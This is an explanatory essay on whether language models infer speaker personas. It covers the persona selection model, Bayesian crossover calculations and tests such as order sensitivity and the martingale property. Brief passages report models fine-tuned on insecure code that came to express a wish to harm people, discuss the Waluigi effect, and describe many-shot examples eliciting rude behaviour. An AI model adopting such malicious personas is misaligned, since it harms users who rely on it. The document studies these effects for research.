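# Do language models infer personas? Behavioral tests of a mechanism against a manner of speaking

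## What is the difference between talking about personas and claiming that a model infers them?

In writing about large language models, a persona is a speaker with correlated traits whose text a model can continue. A model can produce a pirate's log, a physician's letter or a helpful assistant's answers, and people commonly say that it "plays" these speakers. Sometimes they are only describing the output, without claiming anything about how the model produces it. This is descriptive persona talk. At other times they mean that the model holds something like a probability distribution over personas, updates it on the evidence in the text so far, and answers accordingly. This hypothesis about the mechanism is persona inference. Both uses of "plays" fit most single outputs.

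### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. To write a passage, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a large body of text only to predict the next token. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. In post-training, they use dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

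Even a base model can serve as a crude assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript, with a few lines introducing a polite and knowledgeable assistant, some sample exchanges, and then the user's question. The most likely continuation is a polite and knowledgeable answer. This is an example of in-context learning, in which the prompt changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. In a simpler example, the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends after an English word, and the model usually supplies the French.

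Predicting the next token well can require inferring something about the speaker. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, considers a sentence that starts by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so knowing which claims are common is of little help with the rest of the sentence. To predict it well, a model has to guess what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the same point with speeches by Barack Obama, and with a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. Continuing that story well requires keeping track of what he wants and what she doesn't know. The argument shows that a model of the speaker would improve predictions during training, but not whether training produces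 one or in what form.

### Prior, posterior and log-odds

People also guess at speakers from scraps of text, and probability theory describes how an ideal guesser would do it. Suppose an email arrives from an unknown colleague at a firm where one employee in five is British and the rest are American. Before anyone reads it, the odds that the sender is British, called the prior odds, are 1 to 4. Suppose also that the email mentions a "flat", a word that Britons choose 80% of the time and Americans 10%. The word is eight times as likely from a Briton, so the odds rise eightfold, to 2 to 1. The posterior probability that the sender is British is two thirds.

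Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}$$

Here A and B are the two hypotheses, e is the evidence, and the quantity on the left is the log-odds. With logarithms to base 2, the log-odds for the email start at −2, and the word "flat" adds 3, which gives +1. If the sender later writes "queue" for "line", and that word also favors a Briton eight to one, the total reaches +4, which is 16 to 1, or about 94%. Adding is correct only when the two pieces of evidence are independent given the sender's nationality, so a second email that merely quotes the first adds nothing to the total.

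### Personas as a way of speaking

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offered role play as a vocabulary for discussing chatbots. They noted that words like "knows" and "thinks" come naturally but suggest a human mind, while the technical substitutes are clumsy. If the chatbot plays a character, writers can keep the ordinary words and apply them to the character. For example, a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might assert that France are the champions. On this view, the chatbot is playing a truthful, well-informed person of 2018, and the false belief is that character's. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that the framing allows anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

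A language model differs somewhat from an actor with a prepared part, and to describe the difference Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds borrow from "Simulators", a 2022 blog post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. (Shanahan acknowledges in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, that the role-play view draws heavily on the post.) The post separates the simulator from its simulacra, the characters that appear when the simulator runs. For Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, the simulator is the base model together with the sampling procedure, and it never commits to one character. They compare it to a chatbot that has to "think of an object" in a game of twenty questions. At the end, the chatbot reveals an object that fits all its answers. If it generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it never settled on an object at the start.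 Likewise, they write, the simulator maintains a set of possible characters "in superposition", and the conversation narrows the set.

This sounds very much like persona inference, with a distribution over characters that evidence refines. But Shanahan and colleagues expressly decline to say that simulacra are, or could be, explicitly represented inside the system, and they see no need to take a position. Their caution is justified, because their example rules out a fixed object but does not distinguish a model that tracks a weighted list of candidates from one that just produces each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones. They also wrote mainly about base models and called the effect of post-training on the metaphor unclear.

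The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out the general form of this attitude. Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but in practice it is far easier to suppose that the computer wants to win and will pick a good move (the intentional stance). In *Precis of the Intentional Stance* (1988), Dennett calls any system that this strategy predicts and explains an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that we decide whether an object is an intentional system pragmatically, without asking whether it really has beliefs. The strategy even works on a plant. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, predicts a plant's movements by supposing that it aims to get as much light as possible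 and has a belief about how to hold its leaves. A stance is poor if it predicts badly, and good predictions are a reason to keep using it, but they leave open how the system works inside. Descriptive persona talk is a stance in this sense, and Shanahan himself uses the word "stance" for the role-play view.

### Personas as something the model estimates

Andreas makes two claims about what happens inside a language model. The first is that, while predicting text, the model sometimes infers approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. The second is that these representations causally influence what the model writes next.

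Andreas illustrates the claim with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. He trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. A linear classifier then identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time.

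The setup is simple enough that we can compare the network with an ideal reasoner. Suppose that each token is one statement and that A and B are equally large and do not overlap. An A-type author always writes statements from A, while an author who believes everything writes them half the time, so each statement from A doubles the odds in favor of the A-type author (+1 on the base-2 scale). After five such statements the odds are 32 to 1. The ideal reasoner is wrong only when an author who believes everything draws all five statements from one side. This happens in 1 in 16 of those authors' articles, and they write a third of all articles, so the error rate is about 2%. On these assumptions, the best score anyone could get from the text is 98%, and the network's internal state supported that score.

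Andreas built this world out of three discrete kinds of author. His experiment proves that prediction alone can teach a network to represent its authors, but not that large models do so with human text. For real text, he cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and forcing it to an extreme value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

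He also cites a test of truthfulness, in which a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. This is weaker support because the professor prompt also included a wish to answer truthfully, so a model that only follows instructions would have improved too, and changing a prompt doesn't directly reveal anything about internal representations. Andreas concedes that the evidence covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention that are useful for specific tasks. All of it concerns models from 2022 or earlier, but researchers have since made claims of this type about newer ones. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a direction in the internal activations of several models that tracks how far each is in its default Assistant mode.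 Pushing a model away from that direction makes it more likely to identify as something else.

The persona selection model (PSM) extends the idea to post-training. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, state it in four steps. First, pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, post-training "can be viewed as" updating this distribution. Training on an example in which the Assistant answers input x with output y shifts weight toward hypotheses that predicted y and away from those that predicted the opposite. Third, the result is a posterior over versions of the Assistant, which the prompt narrows further. Fourth, the Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the finished product behaves, so one can predict its behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

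Marks and colleagues hold that a model's internal representations of character traits help cause the Assistant's behavior. This is a claim about mechanism, and it could be false. Some of their other language would suit a stance, such as the wording "can be viewed as" and their description of PSM as a mental model they have found useful. They also credit both Andreas and Shanahan and colleagues as forerunners, although only Andreas commits himself to representations inside the model. Because of the causal claim, PSM is best treated as a version of persona inference in which most of the evidence arrives during training and the prompt supplies the rest.

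Marks and colleagues also list what they do not claim:

- that the Assistant persona accounts for everything an AI assistant does;
- that post-training teaches no new abilities (no persona in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it);
- that the Assistant is one coherent character in all contexts;
- that the model always stays in character;
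- that it simulates the Assistant well.

In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic is confident that PSM captures an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less confident that the account is complete, or that it will stay accurate as post-training grows, which it did substantially during 2025. These reservations are sensible, but together they make PSM compatible with many different results, because an odd reply could come from a different version of the Assistant, a lapse out of character, a clumsy simulation, or something in the model that is not a persona at all. Anyone testing PSM has to say beforehand which of these would count as a failure.

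### What counts as a test

Suppose a base model receives a forum thread in which the posters insult one another, and it adds another insult. Descriptive persona talk accurately summarizes this as the model playing a rude poster. Persona inference also fits, because insults are more likely to come from rude people, so the thread could have raised the model's posterior on rude personas and led it to write what such a persona would write. A third explanation, which involves no speaker, is that insulting words tend to follow insulting words. If the model had added a courteous post instead, we could describe it as playing a peacemaker, or say that its prior on courteous posters was strong enough to outweigh the evidence from the thread. Unless we specify in advance what each explanation predicts, neither outcome counts against any of them.

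Writing persona inference as an equation does not help by itself. With k standing for a persona, the hypothesis is

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{next} \mid k, \text{text})$$

Every language model satisfies this equation if one may choose the personas freely. For example, each "persona" could be a speaker who can write only one complete document. The prompt then rules out the documents that begin differently, and the weighted documents that remain reproduce the model's predictions exactly, whatever the mechanism inside. The hypothesis has content only if its personas are speakers whose traits go together, there are far fewer personas than possible texts, and the prior and the strength of the evidence are fixed before the result is known.

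An experimental result can therefore distinguish the two readings only if persona inference rules out some outcome that descriptive persona talk allows. In the forum case, a researcher could measure how far one or two insults shift the log-odds of a rude reply, then calculate how many insults should make a rude reply more likely than not. If the actual number were far off, that would be evidence against that version of persona inference, but "the model is playing a rude poster" would still be a fair description of any rude replies. If the prediction were correct, word association would remain a rival explanation wherever it predicts the same number.

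## What does persona inference predict that other mechanisms do not?

To work out how many rude posts should tip a forum thread, it is enough to consider two personas, a polite poster A and a rude poster B. With x for the thread so far and y for the next post, the mixture over personas becomes

$$P(y \mid x) = P(A \mid x)\,P(y \mid A) + P(B \mid x)\,P(y \mid B)$$

By Bayes' rule, each of n posts of the same kind adds the same amount to the log-odds, provided that the posts are independent given the persona:

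$$\log\frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} + n \cdot \log\frac{P(\text{post} \mid B)}{P(\text{post} \mid A)}$$

The log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the number of shots times the evidence per shot. At the crossover point, this total is zero and the two personas are equally likely.

### A worked crossover

Suppose that 60% of a rude poster's (B's) posts are curt, against 20% of a polite poster's (A's), and that every post in the thread is curt. Each post is then three times as likely under B as under A. If the prior on B is 1 in 1,000, the base-2 log-odds of B start at −9.96 and rise by 1.58 with each post, so A and B become equally likely after about 6.3 posts. The posterior on B is 2.6% after three posts, 42% after six, 69% after seven and 98% after ten. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, A and B become equally likely after about 12.6 posts, so making B a thousand times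 less likely at the outset only doubles the number of posts needed.

These figures are posterior probabilities, which a researcher can't observe directly. Estimating them from the model's behavior requires a test that separates the personas, such as a provocation that B always answers with an insult and A never does. The probability of an insult then equals the posterior on B. If B insulted people only 70% of the time, the curve for insults would level off at 70%, and an insult would become more likely than not a little after B became the more probable persona.

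The calculation is stricter if the shots show the same behavior that the researcher measures. Suppose persona B writes an insult in every post and persona A in one post out of a thousand. Each insult is then a thousand times as likely to come from B, and two insults raise B from a prior of one in a million to even odds. So if a model needs dozens of insults before it starts producing them, either its prior on B was extremely small, its personas differ less in how often they insult, or it doesn't treat each insult as independent evidence.

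Researchers have mostly allowed for the last possibility. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replace the number of shots N with a power of it. Leaving out their term for activation steering (strengthening or weakening a trait by adding to the model's internal activations), the log-odds and the crossover point N* are

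$$\log\text{-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad N^{*} = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional shots lose value. At α = 0, every shot counts in full. At α = 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots, and the crossovers in the example rise from 6.3 and 12.6 shots to about 40 and 158. The same thousandfold cut in the prior then quadruples the number of shots needed rather than doubling it.

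Bigelow and colleagues adopt the discount because earlier work had found that a model's log-probabilities follow a power law in the length of the prompt. The discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, which gives α = 0 for two fixed personas and independent shots. It reasonably allows for shots that partly repeat one another, but fitting it to the data also helps the theory match the results.

### The predictions

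The probability of the shown behavior should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the number of shots, because equal steps in log-odds change a probability most around one half and barely change it close to 0 or 1. With a discount, the curve has this shape when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$.

If an intervention changes only the prior, the curve should shift sideways and keep its shape. In the example, lowering the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 moves the curve 6.3 posts to the right. An intervention that made each post weaker evidence would flatten the curve, so a researcher can distinguish the two by fitting curves before and after the intervention.

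Contrary evidence should bring the curve back down. A polite poster writes a post that isn't curt 80% of the time and a rude one 40% of the time, so such a post halves the odds on B. Two of these after seven curt posts lower the probability of B from 69% to 35%. One such post needn't exactly cancel one curt post, because the effect of each depends on how often each persona writes that kind of post.

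If a model infers a persona by adding up the evidence from each example, the order of equally informative examples should make no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged. The prediction applies to worked examples that stand alone, but not to a conversation in which each post answers the one before.

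A consistent Bayesian's beliefs must also have the martingale property, which means that the expected next belief equals the present one. Suppose the reasoner thinks A and B are equally likely. It sees a 40% chance that the next post will be curt, which would raise the probability of B to 75%. Otherwise, the probability of B will fall to one third. The average is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%, the same as before. The reasoner expects its belief to change, but not to rise or fall on average, because if it expected that, it should have adjusted its belief already.

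Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state the property in terms of predictions. For a sequence of examples Z₁, Z₂ and so on, of which the model has seen the first n,

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1 \ldots z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1 \ldots z_n) \quad \text{for every } k > 0$$

The model's prediction for the next example must also be its prediction for any later one. For example, a drug trial might have results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could invent results for some of the missing patients and then predict the outcome for another. The invented results contain no information about the drug, so over many repetitions the average prediction should not change. If it does, the model is using its invented results as evidence. This property can be tested without knowing the model's prior or what its hidden variable is.

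The remaining predictions follow from a persona being a set of traits that go together. Evidence about one trait should shift others that the prompt never showed, which is cross-trait transfer. Suppose someone asks the next poster whether they would keep a lost wallet, and 70% of rude posters would say yes but only 10% of polite ones. With B at 1 in 1,000, the probability of a yes is about 10%. After seven curt posts it is 51%, although nobody in the thread has mentioned money, and with more curt posts it levels off at 70%. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the traits go together in the training text, and traits that are unrelated in that text should not shift. Because a single posterior drives every trait, the traits that do shift should all do so at about the same number of shots.

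Finally, if a model infers personas, changing only the name in front of the next post should change its prediction. If Dana wrote all the curt posts and Lee is about to write for the first time, the posts are strong evidence about Dana but weak evidence about Lee, who resembles Dana only as far as people in the same thread tend to resemble one another. The model therefore has to keep a separate estimate for each speaker, as it would for the two rivals in the story about the job reference.

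### Four rival mechanisms

Other mechanisms could make a model ruder as the rude examples pile up, without any estimate of who is writing.

- **Copying.** The model raises the probability of whatever followed similar text earlier in the prompt. Curt posts came after the previous posts, so another curt post comes next.
- **Task rule.** The model infers a rule that fits the examples, such as "answer each post in under five words", and applies it. No speaker is attached to the rule.
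- **Fading instructions.** Something was holding the behavior back, for example a line at the top of the prompt asking for courtesy. As the prompt grows, that line loses its force, and the behavior returns whatever the added text contains.
- **Implied request.** A model trained to be helpful takes the examples as a sign that the user wants more of the same, and obliges by playing a part.

Persona inference predicts all seven results. The rivals fare as follows, assuming that a model which infers a task rule does so by Bayes' rule:

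| Prediction | Copying | Task rule | Fading instructions | Implied request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | Possible | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Sideways shift when only the prior changes | Possible | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Reversal by contrary examples | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference to order | If old and new answers count alike | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Martingale property | If old and new answers count alike | Yes | No | Not required |
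| Cross-trait transfer | No | Only to what the rule covers | All suppressed traits return, even after neutral filler | If the part includes the trait |
| Sensitivity to the speaker | Only for the behavior shown | No | No | Only if the request concerns that speaker |

The easiest rival explanation to test is that the model follows an instruction less closely as more text comes after it. A researcher can replace the rude examples with neutral text of the same length, or repeat the instruction just before the final question. If the neutral text changes the model's behavior as much as the examples did, the examples' effect is not evidence that the model inferred a persona.

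### Why the first five predictions say little about personas

The derivation of the crossover assumes only that A and B assign probabilities to posts. They could be two task rules, two genres or two levels of formality, and every step would still hold, including the crossover at 6.3. The curve, the shift, the reversal, the independence from order and the martingale property all come from Bayesian updating over a hidden variable, which need not be a speaker.

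The point holds more generally because of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. As Falck and colleagues explain, under mild conditions, any system whose predictions are exchangeable behaves exactly as if it were doing Bayesian inference about some hidden variable. The martingale property is a weaker requirement that every exchangeable system meets. A model that passed both tests perfectly would therefore act as if it had a hidden variable, but the theorem doesn't determine what that variable stands for.

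Even plain copying can pass these tests. A program could start with a tally of 1 curt post and 999 ordinary ones, add each new post to the tally, and use the share of curt posts as its probability that the next post is curt. After n curt posts that share is (1 + n)/(1,000 + n), which reaches one half at n = 998 and forms an S-shaped curve when n is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Starting with more ordinary posts in the tally shifts the curve to the right, and adding ordinary posts later lowers the probability. The order of the posts never matters, and the martingale property holds exactly. By de Finetti's theorem, this counting is a form of Bayesian inference in which the hidden variable is the long-run frequency of curt posts.

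The counter's log-odds rise with the logarithm of the number of posts, whereas those of the two personas rise linearly. This difference could tell the mechanisms apart, but much less well if α is a free parameter, because α can then make the line curve.

Research on in-context learning has from the start used hidden variables that are not speakers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, consider a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the model has inferred that the document is a short biography in which the nationality follows the name. Their equation is the mixture above with "concept" in place of "persona". They also trained small networks on artificial documents,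 each generated from one hidden concept and none with an author who had traits. These networks learned from examples in the prompt, but networks trained on data without the concept structure did not.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats tasks as the hidden variable that a model infers. The researchers trained small models on text from five artificial generators and fitted four formulas to the models' improvement with more examples. One formula came from Bayes' rule, and the others were two power laws and a logistic curve. All four fitted the whole curve about equally well, with typical errors between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average value, so the curve's shape does little to distinguish between them. When fitted to only the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the next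 best. That counts in favor of Bayesian updating, but the hidden variable was again a generator and not a person.

Bigelow and colleagues applied the same equation to personas and to a task without any, which allows a direct comparison. In the task, the prompt attaches the wrong labels to sentences about finance, so that "positive" might stand for bad news, and the model has to learn the new labels. For this task, the equation's predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's behavior at 0.96, close to the 0.98 average for five personas. The label task needed many more shots, but the equation can account for this with a lower prior or weaker evidence. Its success with personas is therefore not evidence that the model infers personas.

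A failure on any of the five would still be informative. If a model were sensitive to order, it would not be doing exact Bayesian inference over either personas or task rules. Defenders of either account could fall back on the claim that the inference is approximate.

### What transfer and speaker sensitivity add

Copying can't explain cross-trait transfer, because the prompt contains no answer about wallets to copy. A narrow task rule, such as keeping posts short, can't explain it either, because it doesn't apply to wallets. A broad rule, such as "Give the answer a bad person would give", is harder to exclude because it covers many questions. But a model that followed it would need to know which traits bad people share. The rule would then include most of the content of a persona, and the remaining disagreement is whether the model attributes those traits to anyone.

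Transfer can also come from inferring a broad hidden variable other than a persona, such as the date of the text. *The Persona Selection Model* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model could then answer questions about other subjects as if it were the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues interpret this as a change in persona, since someone who uses those names probably lives in that century. A model that had inferred only the date would give the same answer. The same ambiguity arises whenever character traits appear together in a genre, such as the villain's monologue, because the model may have inferred the genre rather than a person.

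These explanations differ in whether the effect depends on the speaker. A date or genre applies to the whole document, so it should affect Dana and Lee equally, while a persona belongs to only one of them. Copying can also depend on the speaker, because a mechanism that copies what came after the name "Dana" would produce curt posts for Dana and not for Lee. Combining the two predictions rules out both alternatives. If Dana's curt posts make Dana more likely to keep the wallet and leave Lee's answer nearly unchanged, copying can't explain the result because there is nothing to copy, and a document-wide rule can't explain it because the rule would apply to both speakers.

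The implied request is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because a model asked to play Dana would also give her the whole bundle of traits without changing Lee. Testing base models can weaken this explanation, since they have not been trained to fulfill requests. So can varying how much the situation explains the posts. If a moderator has told everyone to keep posts under five words, a polite poster will be about as curt as a rude one. The ratio in the equation is then close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so the posts should no longer shift the answer about the wallet. Mere imitation of the examples' manner does not predict this difference.

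*The Persona Selection Model* reports that models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests went on to express a wish to harm people, but the broader change did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request is evidence of following instructions, not of malice. The result fits persona inference well, but it would also fit a model that had learned a rule about doing what the user asks, so tests that vary the speaker are still needed.

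### Why the Waluigi effect needs more than the mixture

The Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, is the claim that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. A mixture of personas alone implies that training on polite replies should make rudeness harder to elicit, although people often present the effect as a consequence of persona inference. In the forum example, each ordinary post halves the odds that the writer is the rude poster, so ten such posts cut those odds about a thousandfold.

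Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, the blog post that set out the claim, reaches the opposite conclusion by adding assumptions about the personas. One is that a rude character can pass as a polite one, so polite replies barely lower the probability of the rude persona. For that probability to rise, something about the training has to favor the rude persona. Nardo proposes that rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them, so an instruction to be polite is itself evidence of rudeness to come.

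Nardo also argues that describing a character in detail takes a lot of information, while describing its opposite afterwards takes very little. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a later post, restates this as S(waluigi | luigi) ≪ S(waluigi), where S is minus the base-2 logarithm of a persona's prior probability. On that scale, specifying a persona with a prior of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the assumption is that it takes far fewer once the model has settled on the persona's opposite. These are claims about which characters occur together in human writing, and they could all be false even if a model infers personas perfectly.

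## Do language models update like Bayesian reasoners as evidence accumulates?

Most of the predictions apply to any hidden variable, so researchers can test them on tasks much simpler than guessing who wrote a forum post. For a biased coin, they can calculate exactly what a Bayesian reasoner would expect after each flip and compare a model's predictions with those expectations. If models handled evidence badly even on this task, it would be less plausible that they infer personas.

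### Learning where a document comes from

Xie and colleagues tested their account of in-context learning on GINC, an artificial dataset whose documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving through a series of hidden states. The current state determines which tokens are likely, and a table gives the probability of each possible next state. The researchers created five concepts, each with its own table, and used them to generate 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. To predict a document well, a network has to infer which table produced it.

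The trained networks then received prompts with up to 64 short examples from a single concept. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) completed 60% of the prompts correctly, a 16-layer transformer 85%, and an older recurrent network 96%. The examples therefore contained enough information for nearly perfect answers, but the transformers weren't using all of it. In-context learning failed on concepts absent from the training documents, which fits the Bayesian account because evidence can't raise a prior of zero.

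The proof behind the experiment adds up evidence over examples, as in the forum calculation. But a prompt strings together unrelated examples, and the transitions between them add noise because they are unlikely in ordinary text. A real biography would follow "Albert Einstein was German" with his profession, not with Gandhi. Xie and colleagues prove that the evidence eventually favors the right concept if the evidence within each example outweighs this noise. Longer examples help because each one contains more evidence.

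The rising accuracy is consistent with additivity, but almost any method of learning from examples would produce it. The model failed the order test. The researchers tried all 24 orders of each of ten four-example sets, and the four-layer transformer's accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set. Differences this large are hard to reconcile with four pieces of evidence that simply add up, though even an exact reasoner might show a slight order effect here, because each stretch of text in the training documents depends on the one before.

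### Do forecasts drift when a model generates its own data?

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest task, the prompt listed 50 outcomes of a process equivalent to a biased coin, and the model generated 25 or 100 more, many times over. One check compared the average of the first generated outcome across these runs with the averages of later ones. Another tested whether a generated outcome was as strongly correlated with distant later outcomes as with the next one. To pass, a model's results had to fall within the range that a true Bayesian calculation produced 95% of the time.

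Most models passed when they generated 25 outcomes, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common with 100 outcomes. The models did worse on other data. Given 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described in words whether each of 80 patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

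The failures over 100 outcomes are the weakest evidence against Bayesian updating. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has a small probability p of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, that is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100, so a model that updates correctly almost every time could still fail over a long sequence. This explains the failures with the bell-curve numbers and the patients less well, because there the models generated only half as many items as they had seen.

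These models date from 2023 or earlier. In the coin task, GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3, and GPT-4 did worse than both. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the reason. If so, the assistants that the persona selection model describes are less consistent reasoners than the base models they came from.

*Martingale Score* (2025) tests the property with a regression that works with any stated belief. If a model updates correctly, regressing its change in belief on its prior belief should give a slope of zero. A positive slope means that a model already leaning toward a claim tends to lean further. For personas, the model would drift toward whichever speaker it already favored. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) uses Falck and colleagues' result to argue that when researchers simulate survey respondents with language models,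 the answers reflect what the model finds plausible and are not draws from a well-defined posterior over a human population.

### Recent examples count for more

Evidence that contradicts a model's initial bias shifts its predictions toward the right value. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models, most from 2024, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Before being shown any flips, every model favored heads on average over 50 phrasings of the question. Telling the base models in words how the coin was biased made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Showing them flips worked much better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 didn't bring them all the way to the right value.

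For the reversal test, the first 50 flips came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. The models' predictions followed the change, so they passed on reversal. But a Bayesian calculation that weighs all flips equally did not fit the predictions. The fit improved when Gupta and colleagues let older flips fade. With a and b as running tallies of heads and tails, each new flip changes them to

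$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + [\text{heads}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + [\text{tails}]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the side that came up and 0 for the other. The predicted probability of heads is a/(a + b). At γ = 1, this is ordinary counting. Below 1, every flip loses weight as later ones arrive, and however many flips there are, their total weight stays below 1/(1 − γ).

| Model | γ, base version | Maximum weight, in flips | γ, post-trained version | Maximum weight, in flips |
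|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |

Gupta and colleagues understate this discount by calling it slight. After 100 flips, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes predictions as if it had seen about eight, and the post-trained version as if it had seen two. Post-training lowered γ in only two of the three pairs, though they write that it generally does so.

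A discount like this makes order matter a lot. Suppose a model starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail and then sees five heads and five tails. Ordinary counting gives heads a probability of 50% in any order. With γ at 0.88, the prediction is 64% if the heads came last and 36% if they came first. With γ at 0.47, the predictions are 98% and 2%, respectively. The Bayesian scaling law that Arora and colleagues fitted and the power-law discount of Bigelow and colleagues leave this effect out because they depend only on the number of shots.

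Fading memory does not break the martingale property, however. If S is the total weight so far and p the predicted probability of heads, the next prediction is

$$p' = \frac{\gamma S p + X}{\gamma S + 1}$$

with X equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model expects X to be p on average, so it expects p′ to be p as well. A model can therefore pass Falck and colleagues' test and still be highly sensitive to order. Mistral 7B may be such a case, since it was among the best performers on their coin task while Gupta and colleagues fitted it with a γ of 0.69.

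With a constant discount, a model's uncertainty about the coin would stop shrinking after a few flips. But Falck and colleagues found that Mistral's uncertainty kept shrinking as the data grew, at a rate fairly close to the Bayesian one. The results may differ because Falck and colleagues used a coin with a fixed bias, while Gupta and colleagues changed theirs halfway through. Discounting old flips is sensible for a coin that might change, so the fitted values may overstate how much these models discount them when the bias is fixed. Likewise, if a speaker's character is fixed, a model should give an early insult as much weight as a late one.

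Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors rather than bad updating. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to distinguish bad priors from bad updating in models that answer in words. The researcher asks the model for its prior and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior that follows from it. The model passes if the posterior it states matches the calculated one, even if its prior is strange.

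### Bayesian on average

The example of five heads and five tails also shows how a model's predictions can be correct on average even though each one is wrong. The model predicts 64% or 36%, depending on the order, when the correct answer is 50%.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, build a measure on this idea. They score a prediction by the extra bits it costs compared with the Bayesian one, where an exact match costs nothing. In the example, each of the two predictions costs about 0.06 bits and their average costs zero. In general,

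$$\text{mean cost of a single order} = \text{cost of the averaged prediction} + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

J is the loss from showing the evidence in one arbitrary order, and it is zero only if order makes no difference. It therefore measures how sensitive a model is to order, rather than only whether the model passes or fails a test of order sensitivity.

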